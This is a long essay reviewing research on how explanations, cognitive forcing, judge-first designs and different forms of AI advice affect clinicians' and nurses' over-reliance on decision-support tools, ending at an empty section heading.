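Many language models now show reasoning steps before their answer, such as "I first considered dehydration, but on reflection". Lack and colleagues argue that these steps can lead a reader to defer in two stages. First, because the steps resemble human thought, she comes to treat the software as something that can reason. This isn't enough to make her defer, since people often ignore humans who reason aloud. She defers when she also believes that the software knows more than she does, a belief encouraged by decades of publicity about machines outperforming doctors. She may then rely on the steps instead of weighing the evidence herself.

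The paper supports its argument with an earlier study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". It argues that AI training should caution users against asking a model for its reasons. The argument is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment of its own.

Step-by-step explanations did improve accuracy in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps help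 doctors find and correct the AI's errors.

Their figures support a narrower conclusion, because the reasoning steps did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong advice. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in 30% of their answers with the steps and 25% to 31% without them. They followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often with the steps, but GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75%). The advantage of the steps remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness, but it was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

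The steps did not make specialists with an average of almost 14 years in medicine more likely to defer to wrong advice, which is the effect Lack and colleagues fear. But a nurse reading a chat assistant's account of an unfamiliar drug interaction has less knowledge to check it against.

### What is known about nurses

The closest study to a large trial with nurses, described by the University of Michigan's engineering school, involved 457 hospital doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can diagnose and prescribe. They used X-rays from real cases to diagnose patients with respiratory failure, and saw an AI's rating of how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was. Half also saw an explanation of the rating. The explanations did not protect them from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Most ward nurses do work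 very different from reading chest X-rays, and no trial seems to have given them the same advice with and without reasons and counted the errors they caught.

In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a 2026 study with nurses and doctors, a children's nurse saw less need for a detailed explanation when software suggests a bed than when it is used to tell pneumonia from another lung disease. This fits the maze studies, in which explanations helped only with the hardest problems. A senior nurse thought that junior staff need explanations most, but junior staff are also the most likely to lack the knowledge to notice a bad one.

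Seven participants wanted explanations that fit the way they already think about a patient. Such explanations are quick to read but least likely to make a nurse reconsider. If she already believes the surgical patient is in pain, a note that pain explains his pulse will reassure her. However, four participants said a plausible explanation could either reinforce or challenge their view.

### Other reasons to provide explanations

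Even if most of these findings are right, an explanation can still be useful after the decision, including for accountability. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, a 2026 study of AI-supported triage, notes that triage nurses remain responsible for judging urgency and may have to justify accepting or overriding a recommendation. Without an explanation of the tool's recommendation, a nurse could be blamed for an error she had no way to investigate.

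Lack and colleagues reply that good clinical studies, not explanations, justify relying on a tool. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they work. This is a sound answer for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, but it is less useful to a nurse who has to explain what she did about one patient. Her own findings are her best defence if she overrode the tool, and a record of what the screen showed her lets others judge whether it was reasonable to follow it.

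Fernandes and colleagues report that explanations may also help novice nurses learn by giving them a structured line of reasoning to follow. Separate evidence is needed to show whether this builds lasting skill.

The third use is finding faults in the tool. Suppose a hospital reviews 40 patients who deteriorated after a low score and finds that in 30 of them the software had used a breathing rate more than six hours old. No single nurse would have seen the pattern, and the hospital could correct the fault for everyone. The review works only if the stored explanations reflect what the software used, because an invented rationale would mislead the investigators.

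These uses do not require showing the nurse every explanation. A hospital could store the full record for reviewers and show her only what she can check against the patient, such as the readings behind the score and when they were taken.

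## Does making the nurse think first reduce over-reliance?

An explanation can reveal an error only if the nurse stops to compare it with the patient. Some designers therefore add friction, a deliberate extra step or delay, to make her think before she accepts the advice. Friction reduced over-reliance in some experiments but showed no benefit in others, including a study of psychiatric decisions. In the best-supported version, people record their own judgement before they see the advice.

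### From checklists to software

Cognitive forcing is friction that requires a mental act, such as writing down a diagnosis or ruling out an alternative. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace it to aviation and medicine. Pilots complete a checklist before take-off, however well they know the aircraft. In a diagnostic time-out, a medical team stops before settling on a diagnosis and asks what else could explain the patient's condition. According to *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025), such techniques push people to consider overlooked evidence, evidence against their view and competing explanations.

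Cognitive forcing draws on the theory that people make most decisions quickly, from habit and familiar patterns, and only occasionally reason step by step because it takes more effort. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) apply this theory to AI, suggesting that people rarely weigh each recommendation and instead follow the tool according to their general impression of how good it is. Training can warn clinicians about such habits long before a decision, while cognitive forcing is applied as they make it. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that forcing improves diagnosis more than training does.

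They also acknowledge that quick pattern recognition is part of expertise. Requiring an analysis could therefore slow down an expert nurse who is already right.

### Four ways to make someone think

Suppose again that software rates the surgical patient as low risk. A designer could add friction in several ways:

- **Judge first.** The nurse records how worried she is, and perhaps why, before the rating appears. She can then keep her judgement or change it.
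- **Wait for the advice.** The rating appears after a delay of, say, 30 seconds. The designer hopes that she will form a view in the meantime, but she may simply wait.
- **Ask for the advice.** The rating stays hidden until she clicks to see it.
- **Give a reason.** She sees the rating immediately but has to write why she accepts it before she can continue.

Letting the nurse request advice, asking her to give a reason, and having her judge first can catch different mistakes. A nurse who is confident and wrong may never ask for the advice that would have corrected her. A nurse who has to give a reason has already seen the rating, and the Ohio State experiment suggests that the rating may have changed how she reads the chart. She could then write a sincere and sensible reason for a wrong decision. Only judging first gives her a view that the rating has not influenced.

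### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three designs with 199 American adults from an online panel. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it. Its suggestions were right 75% of the time, and the rest were wrong because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates on the plate.

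Each participant used two different versions of the software. Some versions showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing versions made participants choose first, wait 30 seconds or click to see the suggestion. One version had no AI. These are the results for the first half of the task, choosing which ingredient to remove:

| Result | No AI | Advice and explanation shown immediately | Forcing |
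|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Even with forcing, people did much worse than people who had no AI on the questions the AI got wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first is better than waiting.

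Forcing also made no significant difference to accuracy across all questions, so if it helped when the AI was wrong, it must have reduced accuracy when the AI was right. In those cases, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, according to a rough calculation from the published averages. This suggests that forcing made people somewhat more sceptical of both good and bad advice.

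Participants tended to handle wrong advice best with the versions they liked and trusted least. This pattern is clearer in the correlations than in the average ratings. Participants rated whether they would like to use the system frequently on a five-point scale, giving the forcing versions 3.62 and the others 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the forcing versions significantly more complex. A hospital that chooses the design its staff prefer could therefore pick the one with which they catch fewer errors.

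People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition, benefited more from forcing. In the half of participants who scored higher on this trait, forcing reduced the share who followed wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. In the other half, the share fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. But when the AI was wrong, both halves improved by similar amounts at spotting the right ingredient to remove. The higher-scoring half's advantage was clearer on the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement. Only that half liked the forcing versions significantly less.

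The participants were lay people whose choices had no consequences, and the photograph contained the evidence they needed. A nurse who pauses to think has more knowledge to draw on, but the chart may not contain the evidence she needs.

### Stronger evidence for judging first

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested the effect of judging first on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university and included 218 of them in the main analysis. The trainees resemble student nurses more than the panel members do, because they were learning a profession and had to interpret a described situation. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement and that the teacher should call on students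 at random.

For each of 12 scenarios, participants chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched an expert panel's. One group answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise, while another saw the advice first. Half of the advice was misleading.

When the advice was misleading, the group that judged first got 53.5% of answers right, compared with 37.3% for the group that saw the advice first. The first group copied the misleading plan and reason in 25.8% of cases and the second in 46.8%. When the advice was good, the groups scored almost the same (65.2% and 66.2%), although the study was too small to rule out a modest loss from judging first.

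Participants who judged first still used the advice. They corrected a wrong answer in 19.5% of the cases with good advice, and abandoned a right one in 10.3% of the cases with misleading advice. The group that saw the advice first copied the misleading advice almost half the time, even though they were prompted to reread the scenario before giving a final answer. This fits the Ohio State finding that advice can change how people see a case, a change that a later reminder may not undo.

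The experiment can't show whether the order or the act of committing to an answer made the difference, because the first group's procedure combined both. Half of the advice was wrong, far more than a hospital should accept in a tool it buys, and no participant had other work waiting. Judging first also helps only if people are willing to trust their own judgement. In the heart-sound experiment, those who judged first seemed to doubt themselves instead of the failing AI.

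### Where forcing has failed

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs also failed there to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

One possible reason is that participants had little to find by thinking longer. Anyone who looks at a photograph of a meal can see the bread that the AI missed, but no detail in a psychiatric case reveals whether the person will become violent. A biased recommendation can also look reasonable in each case, because the bias shows only across many cases. If this is right, a pause would help a nurse notice a mistyped breathing rate but not a score that systematically underestimates older patients' risk.

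Changing the form of the advice may work better against such errors. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI swayed both groups, but flags that only described the case did not.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether people resist bad advice better if they have to write something. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them towards certain options. Participants followed 71.7% of these recommendations when they saw no warning and 53.7% when a warning appeared at the moment of steering. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates. Because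 the participants were divided among five groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but its results give no reason to add a text box to a warning.

Even a general warning can help if people can see the answer for themselves. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified tissue samples by their proportion of dark and light cells. People adopted less of the AI's bias when a message stressed that it could be wrong.

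The content of a forcing question may matter too. Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 online participants in Britain and the United States five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. Before giving their verdict, one group named an assumption behind a step in the plan, another predicted what would happen if the plan's most important step failed, a third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

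People who named assumptions accepted faulty plans significantly less often than those who considered what might fail, so Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions. However, neither group differed significantly on this measure from the people who only clicked "Proceed". The group that named assumptions had the highest raw accuracy, but was significantly less accurate than the "Proceed" group once the analysis adjusted for differences between people and tasks. The study therefore doesn't establish which question a nurse should answer. Users rated the question about failure as more helpful, which is another example of users misjudging what helps them.

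Another approach makes people think by withholding part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar, all with suggestions from an AI. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with the baseline, but full explanations reduced it more. This agrees with the maze experiments, in which explanations helped when they made an error easy to see, because withholding part of such an explanation makes checking harder.

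Evidence on how to reduce over-reliance is thin in general. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The measures tested, which were not limited to forcing, improved reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices. The case for using forcing with qualified nurses therefore rests mostly on analogy, and a hospital that introduces it should treat it as an experiment.

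### What a pause costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses make 1,000 decisions with a tool whose advice is wrong in 100 of them. Without a pause, they catch 40 of the 100 errors. With a 20-second pause before every decision, they catch 60. The pause catches 20 more errors and takes 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours of nursing time. Each extra error caught therefore costs 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes:

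time per extra error caught = length of the pause ÷ (share of advice that is wrong × rise in the share of errors caught) = 20 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20) = 1,000 seconds

Seventeen minutes is a small price for catching a leak after bowel surgery, but a high one for correcting a preference between two similar dressings. The price also depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong. The table keeps the same pause and the same rise from 40% to 60%:

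| When the pause appears | Wrong advice among those decisions | Extra errors caught | Total time | Time per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 decisions | 100 | 20 | 5 h 33 min | 17 min |
| All 1,000 decisions, with a more accurate tool | 10 | 2 | 5 h 33 min | 2 h 47 min |
| Only 200 decisions where errors are likelier | 60 | 12 | 1 h 7 min | 6 min |

The selective pause catches 12 of the 20 extra errors in a fifth of the time. The more accurate the tool is, the harder it is to justify a pause before every decision.

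Besides taking time, the pause can lead nurses to reject right advice. The tool gives right advice 900 times, so if nurses reject 3% more of it, they lose 27 right decisions to gain 20. The meal experiment implied a loss of about five percentage points, which would mean losing 45. The pause could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are much more harmful than those it causes, so a hospital needs to measure both kinds of error.

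Selective pauses are hard to place because nobody knows in advance which advice is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only where a model predicts, from the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition, that it will improve the decision. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also treats need for cognition as relevant to choosing the kind of support. Hospitals may not want to give nurses personality tests, but they could use simpler triggers, such as old or missing readings, low confidence in the prediction or an action that is hard to reverse. These triggers would miss cases in which the tool has complete data and gives wrong advice with high confidence.

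A pause attached to an alert also does nothing when no alert appears. The surgical patient's score was too low to trigger one, so his nurse would never have seen the pause. To help him, the software would have to prompt her to record her level of concern at each round of observations, before it showed the score. If she can do this with one tap after examining him, it may take only a few seconds.

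### When pauses become clicks

A nurse who has to pause ten times a shift could pause about 2,000 times in a year. She may learn to get through the pauses without thinking, as Limongi describes for sepsis alerts. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that forcing has made automation bias worse in some contexts, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors. The experiments described above can't show whether nurses would form this habit. Participants in the meal study answered 26 questions in about 15 minutes, which is too short for it to develop.

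Using fewer pauses is the obvious remedy, and research on computer security warnings suggests others. According to studies that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, people tune out repeated warnings more slowly if the warnings change in appearance. They also disregard messages less when the messages are timed to interfere less with their main task. On a ward, the software could ask for a judgement as the nurse finishes her observations instead of while she is drawing up a drug.

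What the nurse has to do also matters. She can tick "I have considered other causes" without considering any, but she can't honestly enter a breathing rate without counting it. Some nurses will make up the number when they are busy. If a hospital finds that most staff complete the step in two seconds or always enter the same value, it should remove the step, because it takes time and creates a false record of careful thought.

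### When delay is dangerous

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) point out in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that emergency room doctors need help that makes them both more accurate and faster. A pause can slow them down and, if it interrupts them, make them less accurate too. The same applies to emergency department nurses.

Most deterioration on a ward takes hours, so a 20-second pause will seldom harm the patient, although another patient may be waiting. The greater danger is delaying the wrong decision. A nurse who follows a false alarm usually makes an unnecessary check or call, but one who follows false reassurance may leave a patient who is getting worse. She should therefore be able to call for help immediately, even against the tool's advice. Any pause should apply to decisions to wait, such as accepting a low-risk rating for a patient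 she has marked as worrying. She can go back over her reasons once an urgent patient is safe.

Closing an alert is also a decision to wait, but if most alerts are false, having to explain each dismissal makes the nurse spend time on the tool's mistakes. At 20 seconds each, 30 false alerts would take ten minutes of a shift. The hospital should reduce false alerts before it makes alerts slower to dismiss.

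## Should the tool recommend, list options or ask questions?

A pause changes when a nurse sees advice, but the advice is usually still a single answer to accept or reject. Some researchers think the single answer is the problem and that tools should offer options, evidence or questions instead. But *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which doctors who saw a single recommendation did at least as well as those who saw less directive advice, even though the recommended treatment was usually not the best one.

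### Four forms of advice on one decision

Suppose the nurse thinks her surgical patient is in pain, and plans to give him a painkiller and check him again in an hour. A tool with access to his chart could respond in four ways:

| Form | When it appears | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Automatically | "Ask the surgical team to see him within 30 minutes." |
| Set of options | Automatically | "Consider a surgical review now, a second opinion from the senior nurse, or pain relief and new observations in 30 minutes." |
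| Evidence for and against | When she enters "pain" as the likely cause | "For: surgery two days ago, fast pulse. Against: low urine output, last pain score 2 out of 10." |
| Question | When she enters her plan to wait | "His urine output has fallen since midnight. How does pain explain that?" |

A single recommendation takes seconds to read, and it suits decisions where the tool is more accurate than its users or nobody has time to deliberate. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* objects that ready-made conclusions compete with the professional's own judgement. A list of options leaves the choice to the nurse and makes it more likely that at least one suggestion is good.

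When the tool offers evidence or questions about the nurse's own judgment, she has to make that judgment first. Of the kinds of friction in the previous section, judging first had the best support.

### Evidence for and against the nurse's own idea

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which supplies evidence for and against the user's hypotheses, usually without recommending anything. Miller compares two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and points out reasons for and against it. Only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster. This shows which approach people liked, but in the experiments on friction, people's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them.

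According to research on expert decisions, experts use intuition to narrow a problem down to a few likely explanations, then look for evidence about each. Miller's main argument is that a recommendation interrupts this process because it comes with reasons for the software's explanation and little information about the one the expert has in mind. Miller regards even cognitive forcing as a version of the same approach, with the recommendation delayed.

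In a study by Rudolph that Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. By this account, it is fine for the nurse to think of pain first, as long as she then looks for something pain would not explain.

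Software can calculate such evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the finding if it is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of patients with a leak breathe faster than 20 times a minute two days after surgery, compared with 20% of those without one. The ratio is 3, and the weight is its natural logarithm, about +1.1. If 40% of patients with a leak and 80% of those without have a normal temperature, the ratio is 0.5 and the weight is about −0.7. Adding the weights is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so together the two findings multiply the odds of a leak by 1.5. If one in 20 such patients has a leak, the odds rise from 1 to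 19 to 1.5 to 19, and the probability from 5% to about 7%.

Le and colleagues' model treats findings as independent, but vital signs are not. A fast pulse and fast breathing often occur together, so adding their weights counts some of the same evidence twice.

### Does showing evidence work?

Le and colleagues asked 302 lay people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three price bands without a prediction. A third saw only the evidence about the predicted band, without being told which band it was.

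| Result | Prediction with evidence | Evidence on all three bands | Evidence on an unnamed band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 53% | 54% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 24% | 41% |

The group with evidence on all three bands also gave the best estimates overall, on a measure that rewards people for being confident only when they are right. They took no longer than the other groups.

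The model was wrong about half of the houses, however, which favours any design that makes people less likely to follow it. Evidence on all three bands lowered over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and raised under-reliance by about 7. If these effects stayed the same with a more accurate model, the design would do more harm than good once the model was wrong less than about a quarter of the time:

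21 × share of wrong advice = 7 × share of right advice, so the break-even share of wrong advice is 7 ÷ 28 = 25%

The real break-even point is probably a higher error rate, because some people who rejected one wrong price band will have chosen another.

Evidence can also mislead as badly as a recommendation. In a smaller follow-up experiment, the evidence on one house pointed strongly to the wrong price, and everyone who saw evidence on all three bands chose that price. Citations from chat assistants may mislead in a similar way. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) warns that doctors may treat a displayed citation as a substitute for checking the answer. This warning is preliminary, since the paper's analysis of how doctors resisted advice covered only 48 decisions.

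A second test of evaluative AI was less encouraging. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income. Participants in the evaluative group could click to see evidence for and against. Their estimates were on average the worst of the five groups, though the differences could easily be due to chance. They took about 52 seconds per stranger, while people who saw only a recommendation took 41.

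Withholding the answer also did not ensure that people thought the case through themselves. When describing how they had decided, participants in the evaluative group mentioned an average of 1.6 of the strangers' characteristics, compared with 3.1 among people who had no AI. Kornowicz suggests that the evaluative group may have left part of the thinking to the software, although some may have summed up the evidence without listing each item.

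Neither experiment involved clinicians. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) follows the development of a tool that predicts cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. Over 18 months, three hospital clinicians gave feedback on its predictions for nine infants. Technical explanations of the model had not satisfied clinicians. They became willing to trust the tool when a simple graph let them compare its predictions with their own assessments. But the developers showed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, so the study cannot show whether the tool improved their decisions.

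### Questions that challenge a decision

*Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding a second system to a decision-support tool. The first system makes a recommendation, and the second asks the clinician questions that challenge the decision she is about to make.

They illustrate the idea with a man of 40 who has had back pain for over a year. A tool estimated his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and the surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment. His pain persisted, and eventually a physiotherapist there wondered whether he had spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the space around the nerves in the spine. A scan confirmed it, and three months after an operation he had no symptoms. From the start there had been clues to the stenosis: the pain spread to his legs when he walked, eased with rest and was worse going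 downhill.

Haselager and colleagues would generate questions from three sources, which the surgical patient can illustrate:

- **The weakest evidence for the decision:** "A fast pulse is the main sign of pain on his chart. What else suggests it?"
- **The strongest evidence for the alternative:** "He has passed little urine. Could he be getting worse?"
- **Missing evidence that could change the advice:** "Nobody has recorded an abdominal examination today. What did you find?"

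The question about missing evidence is probably the most useful to a nurse, because it sends her back to the patient for information the software doesn't have. The other two mostly reorganize what is already on the chart.

Such questions are harder to produce than the back-pain case suggests, because the physiotherapist who asked the useful one knew how stenosis behaves. Haselager and colleagues acknowledge that decision-support tools handle unusual cases badly because they have little data on those cases, but a system that generates questions from the same data could have the same gap. It would also question many correct decisions.

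The version for back pain was still hypothetical when they described it. In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) have since drawn on Socratic questioning to classify the questions a clinical tool could ask. They discussed the result with two medical and three educational researchers. This feedback can show whether the questions seem relevant, but not whether clinicians who answer them make better decisions.

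### The sepsis treatment experiment

The experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues compared a single recommendation with two less directive forms. Doctors decided how much fluid to give patients with sepsis and whether to give vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The AI found the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them.

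The researchers first checked the AI against the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments doctors had chosen. But it had no such advantage for the patients doctors would most want help with: those with abnormal results in many organ systems and those whose plausible treatments differed widely.

They then recruited US critical care physicians and analysed complete responses from 228 of them, nearly all with more than five years' experience in intensive care. Each treated four to six difficult written cases, choosing from 14 to 16 treatments. Five specialists had already rated every treatment, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one form of advice: a recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options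 to avoid. Everyone also treated one case without advice.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | n/a |

In the main analysis, the only two rows that differed to a statistically significant degree were the recommended treatment and the options to avoid (p = 0.002). The recommendation's lead of about nine points over no advice could be due to chance (p = 0.077), as could its lead over the options to consider (p = 0.14). A supplementary analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice favoured the recommendation over no advice, but the main result should carry more weight. The experiment therefore does not establish that any form of advice was better than none.

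Physicians made optimal choices well over half the time. Always following the recommendation would have produced optimal choices less than a third of the time, so they were not simply obeying it.

### Adapting advice instead of accepting it

Sivaraman and colleagues attribute this result to what they call advice adaptation. A physician sees a recommendation that conflicts with her view, reconsiders the patient, and moves her plan partway towards the recommendation. For example, she might accept the advice about fluid but choose a different dose of vasopressors from the one recommended.

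To look for this pattern, the researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice. This increase was similar whether the advice was good or poor, which suggests some over-reliance. But the quality of the advice did affect how often they chose treatments one step away on the grid. When the advice was good, they chose these less often than unaided physicians did (21.3% compared with 48.7%). When it was poor, they seemed to choose them more often (38.8% compared with 25.5%), and these treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further away.

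One case involved a woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. The AI could not suggest a conditional plan, such as giving fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the fluid failed. Yet physicians who saw a recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional plan for her than those who received no advice.

After collecting the data, the researchers added this analysis to explain the main result. It is based on six cases. Moving towards poor advice helps only if a better treatment lies in that direction. In a different set of cases, the same habit could lead physicians away from the right treatment.

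Another reason not to judge a tool by how often staff accept its advice is that an adapted plan would count as a rejection, even if the advice had improved it. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance miss some of the ways clinicians successfully use AI.

### Why the less directive forms disappointed

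The sepsis researchers expected options to encourage independent thought. Earlier research had suggested they would, including a 2025 trial by Altinger and colleagues in which primary care physicians saw several suggested alternatives. But in the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw options to consider chose a listed treatment in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% without advice, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor lists. Some physicians found opposing suggestions with similar levels of confidence frustrating. They may have put their effort into understanding the list instead of assessing the patient.

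The list of options to avoid consisted mostly of treatments that few physicians would have chosen anyway. When it wrongly included a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. In written comments, 23 participants said they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

Physicians who saw a single recommendation more often reported that it made them second-guess their plan. One wrote that it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision. This supports the idea that one clear suggestion leaves more attention for the patient, but only seven people in the experiment wrote that the AI had made them think harder, and five of them were in this group.

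The result counts against lists of options more than against Miller's proposal, because the software chose which treatments to show in both kinds of list. The experiment did not test Prudence's approach of asking the physician for a plan and then giving evidence about it.

### Smaller pieces of advice

Any of these forms can combine several pieces of information, each of which may affect the user differently. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, call these pieces "reasoning cues". They studied eight, including a risk score, the patient's unusual features, how often other clinicians had chosen a treatment for similar patients, and a recommended plan. They watched six intensive care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while treating four complex sepsis cases, three of them with AI.

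For one patient who had built up too much fluid, 12 of the 19 doctors whose screen mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) considered giving them, and nine of the 12 gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a tool can steer people just by naming an option. A list of options can therefore steer nurses, and so can a menu of hypotheses for which they can request evidence.

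When the screen flagged a patient's history of heart valve disease as unusual, four of the five doctors who saw this looked for more information, because a recent heart scan had found no current valve disease. They concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. Features she shared with similar patients had no visible influence on any of the doctors. Some doctors also doubted their plan when they learned that hardly anyone had chosen it for similar patients. This doubt is useful if the plan is bad but harmful if the patient is an exception.

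The clinicians Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed saw the most value in AI when guidelines leave room for discretion or a patient is not improving as expected. For routine decisions, they mainly wanted confirmation that they were following the guidelines. The study did not measure whether any cue improved decisions.

### Choosing a form for nursing decisions

The teams on the rounds included bedside nurses, who reported on their patients and proposed next steps. In the sepsis treatment experiment, however, the nurse appears only in the case descriptions, giving the physician the readings. Nurses on a ward often have to decide whether something is wrong and whom to tell, so the physicians' results apply only partly to them.

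If adapting recommendations works for nurses as it seemed to for physicians, a recommendation should name an action and a time, so that the nurse can change either one. A physician can accept half of a plan for fluids and vasopressors, but a nurse whose screen turns red can only decide whether to call. If the screen showed "Ask the surgical team to see him within 30 minutes", she could call immediately because the patient's abdomen is hard, or ask the senior nurse to examine him first.

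Partly following bad advice is riskiest when the advice is to wait, just as false reassurance is usually more dangerous than a false alarm. Suppose a nurse would have checked a patient again in 30 minutes, but the tool wrongly recommends four hours and she settles on two. The patient is then checked an hour and a half later than she had planned. A tool can therefore recommend escalation directly, but it should be much more cautious about recommending a wait.

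A nurse who has not yet noticed a problem has no hypothesis for an evaluative tool to assess, and may not record any decision that a tool could question. A cue that points out an unusual feature seems to suit this situation best. For example, "Urine output is less than half of yesterday's" draws her attention to a change and leaves her to work out what it means. However, the evidence that such cues prompt people to look further comes from a handful of doctors.

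Once the nurse has noticed a problem, if the cause is unclear and the patient is stable enough for her to think, evidence for and against each possibility could help her. Miller intends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions that allow time to explore. A routine set of observations meets none of these criteria, but a pulse that stays high after fluids could meet them. A question, like a pause, suits moments when she is worried but decides to wait, especially if it is about a finding nobody has recorded. If the patient may need treatment within minutes, the tool should give her a direct recommendation.

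Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting users open further options. This keeps the screen simple, but people often leave the extra information closed. In Kornowicz's experiment, 37% of the evaluative group did not open the evidence in every round, although it was the only help they had and they were paid for accurate estimates. A nurse with eight patients will probably open extra information less often, so the first screen should flag any missing or outdated reading that could change the advice.

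## Can a tool build on what nurses notice?

Most of the tools described so far start from a patient's readings and give the nurse a result, but a tool can also start from what nurses do. Nurses who are worried about a patient check on the patient more often and write more notes, and software can detect this change and show it to the rest of the team. In a large randomised trial of CONCERN, an American early warning system of this kind, patients had a lower risk of death when the system was used. The trial provides much less evidence about how nurses think, and the way it counted deaths leaves some doubt about the size of the benefit.

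### Worry as evidence

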